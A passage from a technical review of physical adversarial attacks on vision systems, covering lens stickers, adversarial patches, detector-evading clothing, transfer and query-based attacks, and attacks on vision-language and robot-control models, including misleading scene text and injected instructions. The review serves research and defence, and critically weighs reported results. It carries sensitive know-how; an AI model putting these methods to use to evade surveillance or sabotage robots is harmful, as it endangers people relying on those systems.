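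The object also has to stay still, because even a slight movement could misalign the pattern and force the attacker to start again. Han and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to build each scene model and another 30 to 45 to optimise the projection. For now the attack is poorly suited to moving objects, though it might work on a fixed object indoors.

Infrared light can carry a perturbation that people can't see but many camera sensors detect. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small concealed device that shines infrared light on the wearer's face to mislead face recognition. Its reported success rate of over 70% is the share of cases in which the researchers found a pattern that the device could produce, not the share of real attempts that would succeed. A camera with a good infrared filter would record little of the pattern.

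### Dots on the lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a transparent sticker with a few small printed dots over the camera's lens, leaving the object and its lighting unchanged. The same dots appear in every image, so a single sticker has to work on every object of the chosen class, wherever it is in the frame. The attacker needs access to the camera but not to the objects.

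A lens allows very little detail. Light from each point in the scene passes through a broad area of the lens, so a small opaque dot blocks only part of it and shows up as a blurred, translucent spot. Making the dot smaller doesn't make the spot smaller beyond a certain point, only fainter. Li and colleagues describe a spot as a blend of the original pixel $x_{ij}$ and the dot's colour $\gamma$:

$$x'_{ij} = (1 - \alpha_{ij})\, x_{ij} + \alpha_{ij}\, \gamma, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \alpha_{\max} \exp\big(-d_{ij}^{\,\beta}\big)$$

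Here $d_{ij}$ is the squared distance from the spot's centre divided by the square of its radius, $\alpha_{\max}$ is the opacity at the centre, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the spot fades. If $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.3, the centre is 30% spot and 70% scene.

Before optimising the attack, they printed 50 dots, photographed a scene with and without each one, and fitted the formula to the pairs of photographs. This fixed the radius, opacity and fading at values they knew a real dot would produce. Only the position of each dot and its colour, one of ten, were left to optimise, which gave about 20,000 options per dot to search before fine-tuning the positions.

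They filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug from many angles using a sticker with six dots, and ran ResNet-50 on the videos. Across five combinations of object and wrong target label, with 1,000 frames each, the classifier gave the target label in 52.5% of frames on average and the correct one in 26.7%. They report no matching videos without the sticker, so awkward viewpoints may account for some of the lost accuracy, but it is hard to explain by viewpoint alone why the target label appeared in about half of the frames.

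In digital tests on many different images, six dots made the classifier label keyboards "mouse" in 36% of cases, compared with 54.8% in the video of one real keyboard. Ten dots raised the digital figure to 49.6%, but Li and colleagues kept to six on the real lens to make the sticker less noticeable. When they let the optimiser ignore what a printer and a lens can produce, the classifier labelled street signs "projector" in 83% of digital images, but the dots were too bright to print and so opaque that people would notice them.

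## Patches and clothing that fool object detectors

Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers for particular objects, and Sharif and colleagues designed each pair of glasses for one wearer. A printed adversarial patch is more general because it may cause an error even in a scene its designer has never seen.

### The adversarial patch

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the usual limit on how much each pixel may change and restricted the area instead. The patch simply replaces part of the image. They chose its colours by maximising

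$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\big[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

- $p$ is the patch.
- $X$ is a set of training images, and $x$ is one of them.
- $T$ is a distribution of rotations and changes of scale, and $L$ is a distribution of positions.
- $A$ applies the transformation $t$ to the patch and pastes it into image $x$ at position $l$.
- $y_t$ is the target class.

This is EOT with an additional average over images. The background changes with every draw, so the patch can't depend on any particular one.

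Brown and colleagues optimised one patch to make five ImageNet classifiers output "toaster". They tested it at several sizes, pasting it at random positions into 400 images for each size. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases. On an image 299 pixels wide, that is a square about 95 pixels wide. A patch disguised as an innocent design needed about 35%. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well than the patch, so the classifiers weren't just recognising a small toaster.

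They printed the patch and laid it on a table beside a banana. The classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. They published no success rate for printed patches. The patch also worked on a phone app they had not designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues suggest that their adversarial patch works because an ImageNet classifier must give one label to a photograph that may contain several things. The network learns to pick the most salient item, and a patch can be more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this idea with patches that covered only 2% of the image and none of the main object. They used gradients to calculate which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label. Many of these pixels were outside the patch,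 and in some images nearly all of them were. These gradient maps are indirect evidence against the idea that the network responds only to the patch.

Karmon and colleagues also showed that averaging over images and positions helps a patch work on new images and in new positions. A patch optimised for one image and one position failed when they moved it by a single pixel. Patches optimised over 100 images and random positions produced the target label on 74.1% of new images. The task is much easier when the position is fixed. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018), Żołna, Zając and colleagues put a border four pixels wide around each image, covering less than 7% of the pixels, and got the target label 99.66% of the time. Both experiments were digital.

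*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch that can be placed anywhere in a digital image and make the YOLO detector miss the other objects. The patch cut YOLO's mean average precision, the average over all object classes, from 65.70% to 0.02%. Brown and colleagues had expected detectors to cope better with patches, because a detector can give several answers and so could report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana.

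### Why detectors are harder to fool

YOLOv2, which most of the early attacks targeted, divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. Each box has a position, a confidence that it contains any object (objectness) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software discards boxes with low scores. Many of the remaining boxes cover the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and deletes those that overlap it. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region.

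Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that the spare boxes act as backups. If an attack suppresses the best box, non-maximum suppression picks another. Suppose 50 boxes overlap a stop sign and an attack suppresses each one 98% of the time. If each box were suppressed independently, the sign would disappear in only 36% of images. But the boxes share most of their computation, so they tend to be suppressed together, and the attack succeeds more often than that.

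A detector also doesn't receive hand-cropped images, which removed most of the effect of distance for Eykholt and colleagues' classifiers. It has to place its own box around the object, and often places it badly. The usual measure of accuracy is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A score of 0.5 normally counts as correct, and a box of the right size can reach that score while sitting a third of its width too far to one side. The pattern must therefore work anywhere inside the box, at every size as the camera approaches, and in different grid cells as the object moves across the frame.

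### The dispute over stop signs

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran standard versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs, and they found the altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no counts, and said the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

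Lu and colleagues were right that those signs did not fool detectors, but their test could not show much about detectors in general. Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the signs for two small classifiers that take 32-by-32-pixel images, so there was little reason to expect them to fool a detector. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fools a detector.

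In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised a pattern on a stop sign to fool the Faster R-CNN detector across frames from several videos. Tiny changes were enough to fool it on a single image, but a pattern that worked across views had to be very conspicuous. Of three printed designs, only the most extreme worked at all reliably. Changes confined to a small area worked occasionally on stop signs and never on faces.

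The background makes even the successful result hard to interpret. In front of trees, Faster R-CNN detected the brighter print of the extreme design in 1 of 35 frames and an ordinary stop sign in 29 of 35. In front of the sky, where both signs seem to have been hard to detect, it found the same design in 22 of 65 frames and the ordinary sign in 20 of 61.

Eykholt and colleagues replied the same month with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). They showed stickers fooling YOLO in a short video but reported no success rates and withheld the algorithm. Two groups published better evidence in 2018.

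Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked every region that Faster R-CNN proposes. They minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell_i(x', y_t)\Big] + c\,\lVert x' - x_o \rVert_2^2$$

- $x'$ is the altered sign and $x_o$ the original.
- $x$ is a background image, and $t$ is a transformation of the sign before software pastes it into $x$.
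- $m$ is the number of proposed regions.
- $\ell_i$ is the classification loss in region $i$ for the target class $y_t$.
- $c$ sets the penalty on visible change.

The step that chooses the regions has no usable gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore ran it normally, treated the chosen regions as fixed while computing the gradient, and chose new ones at the next iteration. They changed only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the white letters.

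Researchers put each printed sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away. Faster R-CNN recognised the real sign in every frame.

| Altered sign | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target "person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Target "sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| No target | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

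The real sign alongside is a good control because it rules out distance and poor light as explanations. But each row is a single drive, and these were the most conspicuous designs. Fainter versions did much worse indoors. The fainter "person" sign was detected as a person in 13% of photographs, compared with 87% for the stronger version. The signs also tended to fail at an angle of 60 degrees, which the optimisation had not included.

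In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues changed their earlier sticker method to minimise the highest stop-sign probability in any of YOLOv2's boxes. They moved and rotated the sign at random during optimisation because early versions had failed as soon as the sign moved within the frame. They also replaced the penalty on the perturbation's size with one on total variation, because speckled patterns had faded with distance.

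They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one above the word "STOP" and one below it. They started filming each from about nine metres away and stopped when the sign left the picture. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign.

| Detector | Design | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
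| YOLOv2 (white-box) | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The poster remained as effective indoors against Faster R-CNN, but the stickers lost most of their effect outdoors. Even these results may overstate the attack's success. Faster R-CNN reported only objects with at least 80% confidence, so a fairly confident detection could count as a miss. The videos also include frames in which part of the sign is out of view, and the researchers give no matching rates for a clean sign. *ShapeShifter*'s signs also transferred poorly. Six of seven other detectors found the untargeted sign in all 15 indoor photographs.

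Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, which makes a detector report something that isn't there. They put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

The attacks of 2018 showed that a physical object can fool a standard detector. But Lu and colleagues' arguments about why this is difficult held up reasonably well, since the successful designs were all plainly visible and worked best on the detector the researchers had optimised them for.

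### Hiding a person

Every stop sign has the same shape and nearly the same colours. People differ in build, clothing and posture, and there is no fixed place on them to put a pattern. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made a patch for people, printed on a board about 40 centimetres square that someone holds in front of their body. They minimised

$$\alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj},$$

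where $L_{nps}$ is a non-printability score, $L_{tv}$ is the total variation and $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness in the image. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms. Their non-printability score uses only the distance to the nearest printable colour, which avoids the near-zero products possible in Sharif and colleagues' version.

They also tried minimising either the probability of the class "person" or the product of that probability and the objectness score. They pasted each patch onto people in photographs and counted how many of YOLOv2's original detections remained.

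| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Minimises the "person" probability | 77.6% |
| Minimises the product of both | 39.3% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.5% |

The first row is 100% because the detections on unaltered photographs were the reference. Attacking only the class did little better than noise. Thys and colleagues found that it tends to make the detector assign the object to another class, and one patch from these experiments came to look like a teddy bear. A camera that raises the alarm for any object might still react to an object classified as a teddy bear, whereas lowering the objectness score removes the detection.

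They filmed the printed board and judged that it worked "quite well" if the holder kept it in the right place, but did not count frames.

Wu and colleagues measured physical performance more carefully. They lowered the score of every candidate box with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i \max\{s_i + 1,\, 0\}^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of box $i$ and a positive score means that the box contains a person. A box at 0.5 adds 2.25 to the loss and a box at −0.5 adds 0.25, while anything below −1 adds nothing. The optimiser therefore spends no effort on boxes that it has already safely suppressed.

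In digital tests, their patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision for people from 0.636 to 0.107. A plain grey patch lowered it to 0.480, so covering part of the body explains less than half of the drop. They then took 630 photographs at 15 places, with and without printed posters, and the adversarial posters clearly beat the controls. One control was the best patch held upside down. It had the same colours and shapes but performed poorly, which suggests that the detector responds to something specific in the pattern.

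All the posters did worse than their digital versions. To find out why, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls", printed photographs of people that they could dress in small printed patches. The patches on the dolls did only slightly better than the full-size posters, even though the test involved no fabric or real bodies. The researchers attribute most of the loss to the camera. That seems plausible, but the dolls were also printed, so the test can't fully separate the camera's effect from the printer's.

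### Cloth that folds

A board stays flat, whereas a shirt stretches and wrinkles with every step. Rotation and scaling can't imitate this because they move the whole pattern together. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used a thin plate spline, a smooth warp named after the way a thin sheet of metal bends when someone pushes it at a few points. For a point $(u, v)$ on the pattern, the warp gives a displacement in each direction:

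$$\Delta(u, v) = a_0 + a_1 u + a_2 v + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(r_i), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

- $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ shift, stretch and slant the whole pattern.
- $r_i$ is the distance from $(u, v)$ to control point $i$.
- $c_i$ sets how strongly control point $i$ bends the pattern.

If all the $c_i$ are zero, straight lines stay straight. The bending terms let one part of the shirt bunch up while another stays flat.

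To model realistic cloth movement, Xu and colleagues filmed people walking in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard. Software located up to 128 corners of the squares in each frame. Matching the corners between two frames showed how the cloth had moved, and solving a set of linear equations gave the coefficients of a warp describing that movement. They applied these warps to the adversarial pattern during optimisation, along with the usual changes in size, blur and brightness. They also fitted a formula for how the shirt printer altered 960 colours.

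Researchers printed three patterns on identical white shirts and filmed people walking in them. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

| Pattern | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 18% | 14% |
| Optimised without the cloth model | 37% | 26% |
| Optimised with the cloth model | 57% | 47% |

The cloth model raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points against both detectors. It may not explain the shirt's whole lead over the older patch, since the shirt optimised without it also beat that patch. The detectors ignored any detection below 70% confidence, which raises the success rate in every row. The shirt worked well only within about 20 degrees of straight on and 4 metres of the camera. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where the body began to hide the pattern, and fell to 32% when the wearer sat down.

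Wu and colleagues, whose best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs, got the opposite result. Adding thin plate splines made their patch worse, even in digital tests. They think the warps made the optimisation harder. Another possible reason is that they crumpled the pattern at random, whereas Xu and colleagues used folds measured on a moving person. Training on many unrealistic folds would weaken the patch without helping it work on a real shirt. The two groups also used different losses and tests, so this is a guess.

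*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) added the curve of the body, viewing angle and partial obstruction to the simulated wrinkles. It reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving. These are its best physical test results, so they aren't directly comparable with Xu and colleagues' averages.

### Clothes that work from all sides

A pattern on the chest does nothing when the wearer turns round, however well it handles folds. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, covered whole garments instead. A tailor cuts the cloth into pieces and a camera may see any part of any piece, so they made a square pattern that repeats without seams. During optimisation, they treated its left edge as joined to its right and its top as joined to its bottom, and cut out windows at random positions,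 each of which had to fool the detector on its own. They printed the repeating pattern on fabric and made T-shirts, skirts and dresses that fooled person detectors from several directions.

The resulting pattern was very conspicuous. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) limited the pattern to something like ordinary military camouflage in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*. They used a 3D model of a person, as others had done for turtles and cars, but warped the surface at random because clothes aren't rigid. The attacker controls a set of points, and each point determines the colour of the area around it.

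Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, argue that this gives too little control over fine detail. They build the camouflage from small tiles and optimise both the design of the tiles and their arrangement. The arrangement is awkward to optimise because each place in the grid must contain exactly one tile, and a choice like that has no gradient. Their solution, a standard technique, is to compute

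$$\hat{H} = \operatorname{sg}(H - P) + P$$

for each place in the grid. $P$ is a list of probabilities for the tiles, and $H$ is 1 for the most probable tile and 0 for the rest. The function $\operatorname{sg}$ leaves its contents unchanged but treats them as constant when computing gradients. The two copies of $P$ cancel in the picture, which therefore shows one definite tile, but the gradient still reaches the probabilities through the second copy.

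Wang and colleagues tested their method in simulation on ten detectors, from Faster R-CNN to the recent YOLO26, and report an average attack success rate of 86.2%. Thys and colleagues' patch reached 12.6% in the same comparison, at least partly because the simulated camera also moves to positions where a small patch is hard to see. The simulated body is rigid, so the optimisation doesn't include folds. Wang and colleagues hope that many small tiles will survive folding better than one large design. They also made real garments and report that the clothes work at various distances and angles.

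### Patterns that look natural

An attacker can also make a patch less suspicious by creating it with a generative model, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic picture. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the latent vector until the picture fools the detector. Gradients pass from the detector through the picture to the vector, much as they pass through a renderer to a texture. NatPatch (2021), one of the attacks in Wang and colleagues' comparison, works this way. Later methods use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps.

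The disguise limits the attacker to patches that the generative model can draw. An attacker with free choice of pixels could use any of these pictures too, so with perfect optimisation the natural patch could at best equal the unrestricted one. Brown and colleagues' disguised patch needed more than three times the area of an undisguised one, which gives an idea of how much a disguise can weaken a patch. A plausible picture is also not necessarily wearable. Wang and colleagues note that AdvOcl (2024), which uses a diffusion model to design everyday clothes, is mainly a digital method and hard to reproduce on real fabric.

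### Tracking and infrared cameras

Most of these results are per-frame success rates, but a surveillance system usually links detections across frames. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that a missed frame may matter little if the system finds the person again. Xu and colleagues' shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames. If frames were independent, the wearer would stay hidden for ten in a row only about 0.4% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so failures come in runs and the true figure is probably higher, but we can't calculate it from the per-frame rate alone.

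Newer attacks therefore target the tracker, the software that decides which detections belong to the same person. They may make it swap two people's identities or follow someone who isn't there. A swap could be worse than a missed detection because the wrong identity may persist after the person walks out of range of the pattern. Dela Cruz and colleagues want researchers to measure how long an identity persists, which few studies of attacks on detectors report.

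Night-time systems often add a thermal camera, which records heat. A printed pattern may have little effect on it, because ink that changes a shirt's colour doesn't necessarily change its temperature. Attackers have instead used small bulbs, heated patches and materials that block infrared. If the system combines thermal and visible images, a single garment has to work in both. Researchers have built patches for this purpose, and more recently clothing with heating elements that the wearer can switch on. The clothing can look harmless to both cameras while the heating is off, so a test done then could miss the attack.

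## Fooling models the attacker cannot inspect

Most of the attacks described so far relied on gradients from the target model. Someone trying to get past a real security camera can rarely obtain its model's parameters. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on visual perception, 20 of which need white-box access.

An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can optimise an attack against a surrogate model they can inspect and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not optimised for. Alternatively, they can query the target and learn from its outputs.

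### Why attacks transfer

Models trained for the same task often come to depend on similar features of an image, so a pattern that disrupts those features in one model may disrupt them in another. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, the camouflage study from May 2026, Liu and colleagues estimate the overlap between two object detectors by comparing their gradients for the same image:

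$$S(a, b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert_2 \, \lVert g_b \rVert_2}$$

Here $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the attacker's loss for models $a$ and $b$. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

The cosine similarity $S$ between two models' loss gradients should predict how well an attack transfers, at least for small perturbations. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes model $b$'s loss by about $g_b \cdot \delta$, where $g_b$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. If the attacker follows model $a$'s gradient instead, the effect on model $b$ is about $S$ times that of a perturbation of the same length made for $b$. With a similarity of 0.2, the attack is about a fifth as strong.

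The formula is only a guide for physical attacks, because they make large changes, but one of Liu and colleagues' results fits it well. They optimised one camouflage on YOLOv3, a convolutional detector, and another on Swin-T, which uses the newer transformer design. The Swin-T camouflage transferred better to other convolutional detectors, whose gradients were closer to Swin-T's than to YOLOv3's. Both camouflages did poorly against some very different networks, because a pattern optimised on one surrogate tends to overfit to quirks that only that model has.

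### Averaging over models

The usual way to limit overfitting is to optimise against several surrogates at once, known as an ensemble attack. In the notation used for EOT, the attacker maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P_i(y_t \mid t(x'))\big]$$

- $N$ is the number of surrogates.
- $P_i$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the target class.
- $w_i$ is the weight of surrogate $i$. The weights add up to 1.

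With one surrogate, this is ordinary EOT. Averaging over models uses the same arithmetic as averaging over views. If the gradients (3, −2) and (−2, 3) in the two-pixel example came from two models instead of two views, a perturbation made for the first model would again have the opposite effect on the second, and averaging would again brighten both pixels.

An attacker can simulate a chosen range of viewing conditions and draw as many samples from it as they like, including new ones to test the result, but they cannot sample from the set of models that a stranger might be using. They have only a handful of surrogate models, and the target may resemble none of them. Success in a thousand random views is therefore much stronger evidence that an adversarial example will work in the next view than success on the surrogates is that it will work on the target.

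Liu and colleagues therefore chose surrogates that differed from one another. They started with the two least similar detectors in a pool, then repeatedly added the detector least similar to its closest match among those already chosen. This gave them YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, which date from 2018 to 2022. Camouflage optimised on two similar detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than camouflage optimised on mixed pairs. Adding a third surrogate helped, as did adding a fourth, but a fifth added little.

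The drawback of using varied surrogates is that their gradients conflict. Liu and colleagues divide the texture into small squares and adjust the surrogates' gradients within each square until they are perpendicular and equally long. They then average the adjusted gradients, giving more weight to detectors that still find the car. In the two-pixel example, with equal weights, this changes the average gradient from (0.5, 0.5) to about (1.8, 1.8). The direction is the same, but the step is 3.6 times longer because the conflicting parts no longer make up most of each gradient's length.

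Their loss has one part that lowers the detectors' confidence and another that flattens each network's intermediate features where the car appears. Removing the second part lowered success in simulation by 13 points on convolutional detectors and 15 on transformer detectors, which they take as evidence that it helps transfer. However, removing it also lowered success on the surrogates by 19 points, so the second part may simply make the attack stronger in general.

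In the test on a model car, the camouflage fooled the surrogates in 65.7% of cases, convolutional detectors in 72.8% and transformer detectors in 70.6%. The selection method favours unusual detectors as surrogates, and these may be harder to fool, so the surrogates' lower figure doesn't show that unknown models are easier targets. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of photographs or the corresponding rate for the plain car. Attacks built on research models have also transferred poorly to commercial cars.

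An ensemble also involves a trade-off, as a wide transformation distribution does. In simulation, the group kept Swin-T as one surrogate and replaced the other, YOLOv3, with KNet, a model that labels every pixel. The camouflage then hid the car much better from MaskFormer, another pixel-labelling model outside the ensemble, whose overlap with the car's true outline fell from 54.7% to 27.1%. But it hid the car less well from Cascade R-CNN, whose average precision rose from 21.8% to 28.8%.

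### Learning from a model's answers

Without a suitable surrogate, an attacker can estimate a gradient by trial and error. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, did this to design a patterned ball that disrupts robot arms. Each step makes a random change to the whole pattern, tries it in both directions and compares the results:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(P + c\Delta) - L(P - c\Delta)}{2c}\, \Delta$$

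- $\hat{g}$ is the estimated gradient.
- $P$ is the pattern.
- $\Delta$ is a list of random +1s and −1s, one for each colour value.
- $c$ is a small step size.
- $L$ is the attacker's loss, computed from the robot's behaviour.

Two trials give a very rough estimate of the gradient for every colour value at once. For a nearly linear loss and a pattern with $n$ values, the typical error is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the length of the true gradient. The ball's pattern has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values, so the error in one estimate is about 220 times as long as the gradient. The method works only because the errors from many steps partly cancel.

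Yang and colleagues took 500 steps for each combination of two models and 13 tasks, or up to 26,000 trials with the ball. This took about a week in a simulator. With real objects, every trial would need a newly printed ball. The attacker would also have to repeat trials to detect a small improvement, because robots sometimes fail anyway.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used even more queries, 2,048 for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 for a single patch. At one minute per print and trial, that would take 142 days without a break. They searched through the pictures that a diffusion model can draw instead of changing pixels directly. This made better use of the queries. In a simulated test on robot tasks, raising the queries per update from 128 to 2,048 raised the failure rate from 49% to 100%, while a pixel-based attack stayed between 40% and 48%.

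In practice, attackers search for a pattern in software and then make the object. They can make the search much smaller by giving the pattern only a few adjustable parts.

### Coloured light and vision-language models

A vision-language model processes images and text together. CLIP, a widely used one, compares an image with a list of written labels and picks the closest match. Others, such as LLaVA, use an image encoder like CLIP's to describe a picture or answer questions about it.

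Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, tried to mislead these models with a triangle of coloured light. Nine numbers describe it: two for position, one for size, three for the corners and three for colour. A genetic algorithm keeps 50 candidate triangles, combines and randomly alters the best, and repeats this for up to 200 generations. It looks for the triangle with the lowest value of

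$$\log p(\bar{t}) - H(p),$$

where $p(\bar{t})$ is the probability of the correct label and $H(p)$ is the entropy of all the probabilities, which is high when the model is undecided. The attacker needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients.

In the digital test, each of 300 photographs got its own triangle, covering at most about 5% of a square image. The accuracy of four versions of CLIP fell from 93–98% to 11–36%. But the digital triangle is a half-transparent layer of any colour, so unlike real light it can darken an object.

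The same altered photographs also misled larger models. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of questions about the clean photographs correctly and 24% about the altered ones. For LLaVA-1.6, the figures were 64% and 26%. This is transfer only in a limited sense, because the photographs were altered by attacking the type of encoder these models contain.

For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues shone a torch through coloured plastic and a paper cut-out, and filmed objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. Some frames fooled the CLIP models, and selected frames led LLaVA and similar models to call a backpack a vase or a computer mouse a remote control. The researchers give success rates for individual videos but not for a set of objects as a whole. OpenAI's version of CLIP was the easiest to fool digitally but among the harder ones to fool with real light, so the digital results predict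 the physical ones poorly. All these models are from 2024 or earlier.

### One attempt, no access

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested newer vision-language models under stricter rules. The attacker never sees the target's parameters or probabilities, can't query it while preparing the attack, and gets one attempt per case. REDPHYS has 832 questions about scenes such as traffic and robot arms. The images are altered in software, so "physical" describes the subject matter rather than the attack.

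Lou and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 13 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Kimi K2.5 and several Qwen models. Most of the image attacks used a few CLIP models as surrogates. The table gives the average share of wrong answers for some of the attacks.

| What the attacker changes | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.9% |
| A limited region of the image | 33.0% |
| The whole image, by blending in another picture without optimisation | 44.8% |
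| The whole image, by up to 16 colour levels (best such attack) | 54.6% |
| Adds a second image containing misleading text | 49.4% |
| Adds misleading instructions to the written question | 64.8% |

The success rates are less impressive when compared with the first row. The local attack, the closest to something an attacker could print and place in a scene, had almost no effect. The best faint perturbation raised the error rate by nearly 22 points, but it covers the whole image at the same budget that Kurakin and colleagues used, and a camera would probably weaken it. The most successful attack does not change the image and requires the attacker to control the question.

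Lou and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026 with explicit reasoning switched off. The error rates may differ with reasoning on or for later models.

### Text that a model can read

A sticker with ordinary words can also mislead a vision-language model, which may treat the text as a label or an instruction. Unlike an optimised pattern, the sticker can be read by people, and the attacker needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model to make it. It is likely to survive printing and distance fairly well, since letters are meant to be legible under those conditions.

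*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text in images lowered accuracy by 26% on average. It also describes SceneTAP, an attack that uses a language model to choose wording and placement that suit the scene, and that misled models in physical settings. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes another attack, CHAI, in which text in a scene influenced what a robot did.

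*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) measures how attack success changes with factors that affect the text's legibility, including font size, rotation, blur, noise and contrast. For a robot, these would depend on where it is standing.

### Printed patches and robot arms

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. An error on one frame may not matter, because the model receives a new image moments later and can correct the robot's movement. Researchers therefore measure whether the robot finishes the task.

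The clearest physical result comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They put a printed patch 18 centimetres wide in view of a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B, a 2024 model. Over 50 trials per condition, the robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The attack isn't black-box, because it needs information from inside the model, but the researchers optimised each patch using only the first part of a task and then left it unchanged.

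The physical robot tests did not include an ordinary patch of the same size, which might also have caused some failures. In Han and colleagues' simulation, adding a normal-looking patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. That 16-point change is much smaller than the drops of 60 and 50 points on the physical robot.

Yang and colleagues' ball is closer to the black-box case, since they designed it from the robots' behaviour alone. They 3D-printed it with a radius of three centimetres and placed it near a real two-armed robot. Average success over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% with the RDT model and from 60.2% to 28.4% with Pi0. These drops were about four-fifths as large as those in simulation. They queried both models while designing the ball, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would also fool a model they hadn't queried.

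This test also lacked a plain ball for comparison, and the omission matters more here. Random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects had already reduced Pi0's success in the simulator from 75.1% to 35.4% without any attack, so an ordinary ball might cause much of the drop seen under attack.

Han and colleagues used a printed patch to stop a third type of robot arm. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they took the patch away, and froze again when they put it back. They did not report a success rate.

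Evidence on whether attacks transfer between robot models is mixed, and the figures come from simulation. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) proposed a single patch, optimised over many images and positions, that was intended to work on unknown models. When Han and colleagues tested it on π0-FAST, the robot failed in 26.0% of trials, versus 20.8% with an ordinary patch.

A newer patch did much better. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised it on just one model, FastWAM, while averaging over ten tasks and random changes of rotation, brightness and contrast. This is closer to EOT than to an ensemble attack. They pushed the model's internal representation, just before it outputs an action, as far as possible from its normal state, rather than aiming for a particular wrong movement. They placed the patch, 25 centimetres square, under an object that the robot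 had to move. Each figure in the table shows how often the robot completed its task over 400 trials.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
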